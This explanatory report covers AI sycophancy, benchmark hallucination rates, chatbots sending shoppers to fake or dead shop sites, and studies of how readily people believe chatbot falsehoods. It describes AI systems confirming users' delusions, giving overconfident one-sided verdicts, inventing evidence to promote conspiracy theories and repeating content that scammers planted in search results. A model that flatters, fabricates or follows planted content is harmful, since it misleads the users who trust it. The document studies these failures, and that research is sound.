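Ignorance is the weakest explanation for the most blatant cases. Opus 4.5 could identify conversations in which Claude had confirmed a delusion, so at least one model in the same family had the relevant knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because Opus had detailed written instructions and could read the whole conversation, and most of the conversations came from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the shopping experiment is also evidence against ignorance, because the assistant's claims changed much more than its internal probabilities.

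It is easier to recognize terrible advice than to know what would improve someone's life. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use from 2025, one led by Kirk and the other by Luettgau, that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In Luettgau's trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice. The models may have been unable to identify what would help, or a conversation may not have given anyone enough information to tell. The trials don't distinguish between these possibilities, but either could explain why advice that sounds sensible does so little good.

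A misplaced reward is the explanation with the best experimental support, because changing the reward in the shop changed how well the simulated customers did. The evidence from Claude is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited bad replies, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral decision for them, and had Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large groups of these answers. If it gave higher scores to answers that took over the user's judgment, such answers should have been selected more often as the groups grew.

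The share of these answers barely changed. The preference model didn't favor them as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it didn't select against them either. This supports a milder version of the reward explanation, in which training doesn't account for users' judgment rather than working against it. However, the prompts were artificial, and the grading was noisy enough that some nearly identical answers received different grades.

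Claude's limited knowledge of the circumstances best explains the partner example. Claude hears one side of the relationship, and general knowledge of psychology can't establish whether a particular man is manipulative. In the shop example, the assistant had the product table, but the raters didn't know how the purchase would turn out, so they rewarded the assistant for the wrong thing. Missing information and misplaced reward can therefore be different stages of the same failure.

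More personal information may not help by itself. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model with a stored record of a user's values might be less likely to distort them. But user profiles made models more sycophantic in the Meta experiments, and a model that learned to agree during training may use personal details to make its agreement more convincing. Missing information also doesn't fully explain the confident verdict on the partner, because an answer based on few details could still acknowledge that it reflects only one side. A plausible further explanation is that training rewarded the model for sounding sure.

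### What developers aim for and what they measure

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often use such documents to generate training examples, although human feedback still plays a central part. Companies can therefore train for goals that raters don't reward. Anthropic says its goal in conversations like the one about the partner is to give balanced, helpful advice, and acknowledges that no training is completely effective. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly promised to weigh long-term satisfaction.

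Testing whether a model achieves such aims is harder than stating them. HumanAgencyBench, released in 2025 by Sturgeon and co-authors, tests how often assistants' behavior supports human agency. Such a benchmark can detect when a model makes a decision the user should have made, and outsiders can use it to compare companies. But it doesn't measure what happens to the people who receive the replies. A reply that encourages someone to think through a career change could score well even if the person then makes a terrible choice.

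Every such test also depends on some view of welfare. A survey of how contented people feel is closest to hedonism, and the chatbot that invented messages from the teacher's students could score well on it. A test of agency is based on the view that making one's own decisions is valuable even when doing so brings no extra pleasure. Randomized trials that follow people for months can measure several outcomes at once, but a company may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

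Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over many messages. For example, drafting one difficult text message is ordinary help, but a user who sends fifty drafts unchanged may have stopped speaking for themselves. Sharma and colleagues want developers to train on long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and to work with clinical psychologists to design tests for vulnerable users.

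### The paternalism objection

If approval is a poor guide to welfare, a developer might train a chatbot to act on its own assessment of what is good for the user. The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. People usually have more information about their own lives than a chatbot does, and they have a right to make choices that others consider foolish. A model that steered millions of users toward one company's idea of a good career or marriage could do a lot of harm, even if it was trained to benefit them.

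The Claude study is open to a version of this objection. Its grading instructions treat it as a warning sign when users regularly ask Claude to judge right and wrong or to make significant personal decisions for them. But some people want a second opinion, and some know they are bad at writing difficult messages. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't always harmful, and that the high ratings may reflect a real desire to defer. Their examples of distorted value judgments also include Claude calling users' partners "abusive". Some of those partners may well have been abusive, and a user in danger could need to be told so plainly.

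Telling a shopper that a phone has no 5G doesn't override their choice, since they can still buy it, and it gives them information they need to choose for themselves. The false answer about 5G interfered with that choice, so giving people what they approve of doesn't necessarily respect their autonomy. The objection that a chatbot is overriding people's choices is much stronger when it withholds an answer, refuses a legal request or exaggerates a risk to change someone's behavior.

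Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers aim to build a good assistant rather than one that satisfies preferences or maximizes welfare. A good assistant would be unsure what a person wants, admit that some options can't be ranked, and help the person make an informed choice without trying to optimize their life. If asked about the partner, it might describe what manipulation usually looks like, point out that it has heard only one side, and ask what happened. This avoids the worst kind of paternalism, but someone still has to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone affected should negotiate those standards, which would be fairer than leaving them to the companies but much harder to organize.

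Another reply is to use the person's own informed judgment as the standard, which is roughly what training with hindsight does in the shopping experiment. This works well when there is a fact to discover, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, but less well when the advice changes the person who judges it. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to leave a partner may later be glad, partly because the chatbot changed how they remember the relationship. A system trained to win later approval could get it by changing what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that developers also need to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation, though they concede that it isn't clear how.

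Sharma and colleagues think that when a user is in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before helping them reach their own decision. Most doctors would agree, but a chatbot has to recognize the crisis from text alone. If it is too quick to infer a crisis, it will treat ordinary sadness as an emergency and patronize people who only wanted to talk.

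## How often do current systems state falsehoods?

A leading model's error rate can be about 5 percent or about 60 percent, depending on the test. Much of the difference comes from which questions researchers ask, whether the model can search the web, and what they divide the number of errors by.

### Scores without web access

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models must answer from what they learned in training, without searching. Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong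 ones.

On November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68 percent of answers right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4 percent, followed by Carbon at 11 percent.

A model can have a very low hallucination rate without knowing much. Argon's 4 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, so a model can lower this figure by abstaining. Since Argon wasn't in the top three by net score, it must have got fewer than half of all the questions right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless described Carbon as "the least likely to hallucinate", apparently because it had the best net score. Few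 people could use Carbon then, because Google was offering it to cybersecurity defenders first.

### One model, three error rates

Fable 5.1's results show how much the denominator matters. Its accuracy was 68 percent and its net score was 46, so it got 68 − 46 = 22 percent of the questions wrong. The remaining 10 percent were partial answers or abstentions. Out of every 100 questions, the same 22 errors therefore give three different rates:

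- 22/100, or 22 percent of all questions
- 22/90, or 24 percent of the answers that were clearly right or wrong
- 22/32, or 69 percent of the questions it failed to get right, which is Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate

The table applies the same arithmetic to Carbon, working back from its net score and hallucination rate. The figures are rounded.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
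|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Partial or no answer | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong, out of clearly right or wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |

Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone looking for ideas to check later may prefer Fable, while someone who plans to act on the answer without checking would probably be better off with Carbon.

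The share of confident answers that are wrong, 24 or 7 percent here, is the most relevant figure for a user who has just received one. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model can detect the limits of its knowledge, but it can rise when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered half of the 10 questions in every 100 that it now doesn't fully answer, it would make no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate would rise to 22/27, or 81 percent. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported the same rate for GPT-5, which got about half of all questions wrong, compared with 22 percent for Fable.

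### Hard questions and long answers

These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because benchmarks leave out questions that are too easy to show differences between models. Artificial Analysis removed such questions from its October version. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that began with questions reflecting the interests of many users, all answerable from Wikipedia, and then kept only those that were challenging for models. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 percent of 900 easy questions wrong and 40 percent of 100 hard ones. Its overall error rate is 4.9 percent, but its error rate on a benchmark with only the hard questions would be 40 percent.

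Tests also mark some correct answers as errors because the answer key is wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong. If 3 percent of a test's reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 97 percent.

The share of answers containing a falsehood also depends on their length. OpenAI limited SimpleQA to short answers because they are easy to grade, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) acknowledges that doing well on them may not carry over to long replies, which can contain dozens of factual claims. If each of 20 claims has an independent 2 percent chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. A company could therefore report an error rate of 2 percent per claim while a critic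 reported that about a third of its answers contained a falsehood, and both reports would be accurate.

HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, tests how often models hallucinate in longer exchanges. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions each time. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Professionals need exact details in these subjects, so the figure is a poor estimate for simple everyday questions, but it is a useful warning for anyone who wants a detailed legal or medical answer with references.

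### Have error rates fallen since 2024?

Error rates on short factual questions have fallen, though unevenly. When OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half of the questions right. In a February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 percent correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 was right far less often but abstained more, so its share of wrong answers was similar, at 30 percent compared with Gemini's 28 percent.

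On AA-Omniscience, higher accuracy also did not mean fewer errors. In the original November 2025 paper, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, each answering 39 percent of questions correctly. Grok 4 also got about 39 percent wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* then reported that Google's new model was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. But its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was only 13, so it still got about 40 percent wrong because it abstained less.

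Models became more cautious in 2026. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that in March, a version of Grok 4.20 had a hallucination rate of 22 percent, a record low at the time. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The same model was well behind its main rivals on general ability, so a weaker model can be more likely to decline a question it can't answer. By late April, Artificial Analysis listed a later version at 17 percent, while the highest accuracy, from GPT-5.5, was 57 percent. By November, the lowest hallucination rate was 4 percent and the highest accuracy was 68 percent.

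The November figures come from a revised set of questions, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing them directly with earlier figures. But most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement. The evidence supports the claim in Bengio's review that hallucinations have become less common, but not the claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that language models no longer hallucinate.

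Longer reasoning before answering has helped, but not consistently. HalluHard found that reasoning generally reduced hallucinations, but models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. On AA-Omniscience, raising Fable 5.1 from its second-highest reasoning setting to its highest added only one point of accuracy. Such a small gain is what one would expect if the missing facts are arbitrary, like birthdays.

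Model size helped more on HalluHard. Without search, the smallest GPT-5 model hallucinated in 85.1 percent of cases and the full GPT-5 in 71.8 percent. The rate for the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking was 53.8 percent.

Errors also remain common when a question contains a mistake. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes how the British consumer organization Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest an annual Isa allowance of £25,000. The allowance, which is the amount people in the UK can put into tax-free accounts each year, was actually £20,000. ChatGPT missed the error and gave advice that could have broken the tax rules. A benchmark that asks "What is the annual Isa allowance?" would not reveal this problem, because that question contains no mistake.

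### What web search changes

On HalluHard, search prevented many errors. The researchers used the search function that each company supplies with its model, and they checked separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the share of cases with errors. Its last two rows cover only the research questions.

| Model and type of error | Without search | With search |
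|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, any hallucination | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, any hallucination | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, faulty reference | 38.6% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, claim not supported by its source | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search reduced Opus's faulty references by about four-fifths and its unsupported claims by about two-thirds. Unsupported claims were much more common to begin with, and even with search they were four times as common as faulty references. A reader who clicks a link and finds a real paper has ruled out only the rarer problem, and still has to read the paper to check whether it contains the claim.

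But retrieval can also replace invented errors with copied ones, as tests of web addresses show. In July 2025, the security company Netcraft published a test in which GPT-4.1 models supplied login addresses for 50 brands. *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* (Captain, 2025) reports that 33 of the 97 domains they gave didn't belong to the brand. Five of the 33 belonged to unrelated companies, and the rest were unregistered or inactive. Netcraft identified none of them as active phishing sites. It didn't say that the models could search, so they probably invented many of these addresses. Invented addresses are dangerous mainly because a criminal could register them later.

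A chatbot that searches the web can instead send people to existing scam sites. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of British retailers' sites, including Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, among ChatGPT's shopping results. Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that the copies offered discounts of up to 80 percent, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing. Ask Silver's Anna Jones suggested that scammers may have planted the pages for chatbots to find. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index, but this does not prevent new copies from appearing in the results.

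Planting a falsehood can take very little effort. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a famous hot dog eating champion. This was presumably easier because few other pages discussed his eating record. The marketing agency Fractl ran a similar test by placing a fictional company in simulated search results. Models recommended the company in up to 100 percent of runs, ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026. That figure is a maximum, and simulated results may be easier to manipulate than a real search engine. But a model that accepts the top results without checking them has no protection when those results are false.

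### The Podqi shopping audit

The most detailed recent evidence on bad pages comes from Podqi, which sells brand protection. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, five shopping questions about 151 brands. The questions included where to buy a brand and whether it had regional websites. The Verge published the results in November. Each service gave 2,265 answers, and a risky site appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's.

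Podqi's "risky" category includes dead sites as well as suspected fake shops. Of the 718 domains in it, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). A dead site can't take anyone's money until somebody buys the address and opens a shop there. Podqi also counted a site as risky when the chatbot warned against it. The headline of Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026), that chatbots recommended fake shops in up to 15 percent of answers, therefore overstates the finding.

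Across the three services, 9 percent of answers contained a risky site. Of those answers, 57 percent presented the site as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent gave a warning. So about 5 percent of all answers recommended a risky site, and some of those sites were dead. The share was higher when counted by domain. Of the 4,437 domains that Podqi examined, 718 (16 percent) were risky, probably because a brand's real site appears in many answers but counts as only one domain.

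ChatGPT warned users in 24 percent of the answers where it showed a risky site, compared with 2 percent for Perplexity, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*. In an answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that discount marketplaces were full of copies but still cited a dead domain as a source. Perplexity presented the wrong page as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and called it the best place to start looking for authentic goods.

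Questions about regional websites produced risky sites in 16 percent of answers, the highest rate of the five question types. About 40 of the brands had no regional shops, so the question contained a false assumption, as did the one about the Isa allowance. Scammers can exploit this assumption by adding a country's name to a brand's, and 36 percent of the risky sites in these answers had a country ending or a region in their address. Asking where to buy a brand produced risky sites in only 6 percent of answers, but just one of those 82 answers included a warning. Large brands had problems about half as often as small ones, perhaps because their real sites are easier to find.

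Podqi has a commercial interest in these results, since companies that worry about fake shops are its potential customers. Madhappy, one of the brands it tested, is already a customer. Podqi chose the brands in advance, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and wrote the questions itself. It also classified the sites with different AI models in its two rounds of testing. These choices could easily have raised the overall rate, but they don't obviously explain the gap between Perplexity and Gemini, which answered the same questions.

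Another company, Searchable, found a similar pattern in July 2026 using more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Among answers that included web addresses, 10 percent of Perplexity's led to a dead link, a copy or a different business, compared with 4 percent for ChatGPT and 5 percent for Gemini. The two audits used different questions and definitions, so they reasonably support ranking Perplexity last but not ranking ChatGPT against Gemini. When asked about Podqi's results, Perplexity said it was consistently the most accurate AI in research tests and had never claimed to be right all the time. It didn't explain the Stüssy answer. Google said Gemini shows links so people can check its answers, and OpenAI said it was still improving its protections.

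### What error rates leave out

Podqi's researchers didn't observe any shoppers, so they couldn't tell how many would have clicked on a fake shop, trusted it and entered a card number. The same limit applies to audits of health advice and election information. Real users may notice a strange address, ask a follow-up question, or phrase their questions in ways a researcher wouldn't think of.

In a 2025 survey of 14,003 adults by the security company Norton, 36 percent planned to use ChatGPT for help with holiday shopping. But when Captain asked Norton how many shopping scams involved AI assistants, the company had no figures. It did have figures for social media, where 40 percent of the previous season's holiday shopping scams took place. Norton may lack figures for AI assistants because they caused very few losses by comparison, or because victims didn't know or remember where they found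 the link.

More people can receive false answers even when a chatbot's error rate falls. If the error rate halves while the number of questions triples, the number of false answers rises by 50 percent.

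## Do people notice the falsehoods, and do they believe them?

A false answer does little harm to a reader who recognizes that it is false, but in most experiments people recognized few of the falsehoods. They often adopted the AI's mistakes and felt more confident afterward. However, most participants were paid, and in many studies the researchers had told the model to mislead or persuade, so the results apply only partly to ordinary use.

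### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each tried seven puzzles. A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

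Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. They used its answer 93 percent of the time when it was right and 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71 percent of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and about 32 percent of the others.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. People working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, and access to a faulty chatbot raised this to about 69 percent. This increase of about 14 percentage points is an average over all the puzzles, including those people answered without consulting the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, it raised their error rate by about 27 points.

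Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, 450 people online rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

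Shaw and Nave call the behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to support one's own reasoning. They recorded people's answers but not their thoughts, so some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In an experiment with 485 people, a 30-second time limit lowered scores but didn't reliably change how often people followed wrong answers.

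Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild" (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Puzzles are unusual because anyone can check the answer with a little arithmetic. A reader who gets a false date or an invented citation has to look elsewhere to check it.

### Conversational style, wording and length

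People may trust a chatbot's wrong answer more when it is written in a conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. Some answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the style was more conversational.

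McVerry doesn't report how large the difference was. If nearly everyone starts out rejecting a claim, it can become more credible and still not be believable. Sundar suggests that conversational replies weaken the common assumption that machines lack human intuition, because the replies seem tailored to the person's question. This might also help explain why people followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot, but Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues caused the behavior, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

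The best evidence on message length comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average, while the AI wrote 294 and replied almost instantly.

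Practicing against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over them disappeared. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The amount of information seems to matter more than the number of words, since the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and 12 with it.

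Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its advantage. However, the researchers measured wording rather than varying it, so a confident tone could still matter in other settings, such as a one-sentence answer to a factual question.

Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05, where 0 means no relationship) with participants' impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

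People who set out to evaluate answers can miss errors too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

A model asked only to be persuasive can produce falsehoods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues, then used another model to check 466,769 of the resulting claims. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

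The models were mostly accurate, with 81 percent of their claims rated more true than false. But the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. Under the instruction to provide facts, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 13 points less accurate.

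The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose among at least a dozen possible replies. This made two openly available Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims 2.2 points less accurate. As with training on approval, the procedure did not directly reward falsehood.

The falsehoods themselves probably did not persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model asked for a lot of evidence runs short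 of facts it can reliably recall and makes up the rest.

If so, a model could be accurate without being much less persuasive, but people who want persuasion have little reason to insist on accuracy. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. With those methods, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

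### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Other researchers have told models that they may lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model that argued for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking model classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

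The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the team had removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the team told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth divided 1,272 people among four newer models, which were also allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that were false when it promoted the theory.

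| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people's beliefs about as far away from the truth as toward it. Models that made more false claims were not always more persuasive. The proportion of false claims was about half as high for Claude as for Gemini, but Claude increased belief at least as much.

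When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent, so participants' belief fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false. A commercial model can therefore resist such instructions, but the results from Claude, Gemini and Grok show that developers' ordinary safeguards didn't ensure that a model would.

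Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its persuasive effect by nearly two-thirds when it was told to promote a false theory, and left it about as effective at debunking. One reason for the reduction is that GPT-4o stopped cooperating in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory. In these conversations, it often introduced accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when it cooperated, it was only 64 percent as persuasive as the standard version.

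The remaining persuasion came largely from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model can mention a real secret government program and leave the reader to infer that a different one exists. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Checking each sentence separately would miss much of this paltering.

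### Corrections and better-informed readers

The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least at first. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were told that the AI might have lied, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behavior. Confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then dropped to 10 percent after the correction. But these corrections came immediately and with an explicit warning, while someone who gets a false answer from an ordinary chatbot may never learn that it needs correcting.

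Debunking also had some advantages over promotion. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points and increased the share willing to post against it by 22. Promotion had much smaller effects, perhaps because people are more careful about what they claim in public.

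These results support work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who reported in 2024 that conversations with AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They also show that models inform and mislead people in much the same way. Each conversation supplied many specific claims, and participants had no quick way to tell which were true.

Chatbots can inform people about politics too. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. People who discussed political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, about as much as people who searched the web themselves. The trials measured the net effect of typical answers, including their errors, so people could still be easily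 misled when an answer is wrong.

Users' own reports of learning are weaker evidence. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statement that they understood the political landscape better. But the participants in Hackenburg's contest with human persuaders also felt they had learned from false claims.

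### How far the results apply to ordinary users

A wrong answer that researchers planted looks much the same to a reader as one that a model invented, so Shaw and Nave's results and Liao and Sundar's are some evidence of how people respond to unprompted errors. The main difference from ordinary use is the error rate. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Liao and Sundar's was always wrong. A real chatbot that is usually right may earn more trust, and its occasional errors may be harder to spot.

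The conspiracy experiments are further from ordinary use. They show what a model can do for someone who wants to deceive people, but a user who asks a chatbot about chemtrails hasn't told it to invent evidence or keep arguing. The closest ordinary equivalent is probably a sycophantic model agreeing with someone who already believes a theory. Costello and colleagues excluded firm believers, so their results don't show how that conversation would go.

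Payment and the rules of a study can affect the results in either direction. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other sources, while an ordinary user can open another web page or ask a friend. Conversations in the contest with human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, a long time for an unpaid person to discuss a policy with a stranger. But participants in the conspiracy experiments read beforehand that the information might not be accurate, while ordinary users usually choose to ask a chatbot because they expect a useful answer.

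Across the four conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Frequent users may have learned from past errors to be more cautious, but they may also differ from other people in ways the researchers didn't measure. Political views and age were not reliably associated with susceptibility.

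A single conversation also has much less effect after several months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single mistaken answer on politics, but less so when someone acts on an answer the same day. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

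### What makes readers more careful?

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent). The reduction was small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations didn't move people very far even without the warning.

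Telling participants which side the model would take added no significant protection. The warning didn't significantly reduce their general trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it made people wary of persuasion in particular. That is plausible, but the experiments included no model meant to give a balanced or accurate account. A warning that halves the effect of a misleading conversation might also halve the effect of one that corrects a false belief.

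A less detailed warning did not help in Liao and Sundar's experiment. They compared versions of the health assistant with a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a verification button that users had to click before continuing, an optional verification button, or none of these. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. Some of them may have clicked because they already doubted the answer, so comparing them with people who didn't click probably overstates the benefit of an optional button.

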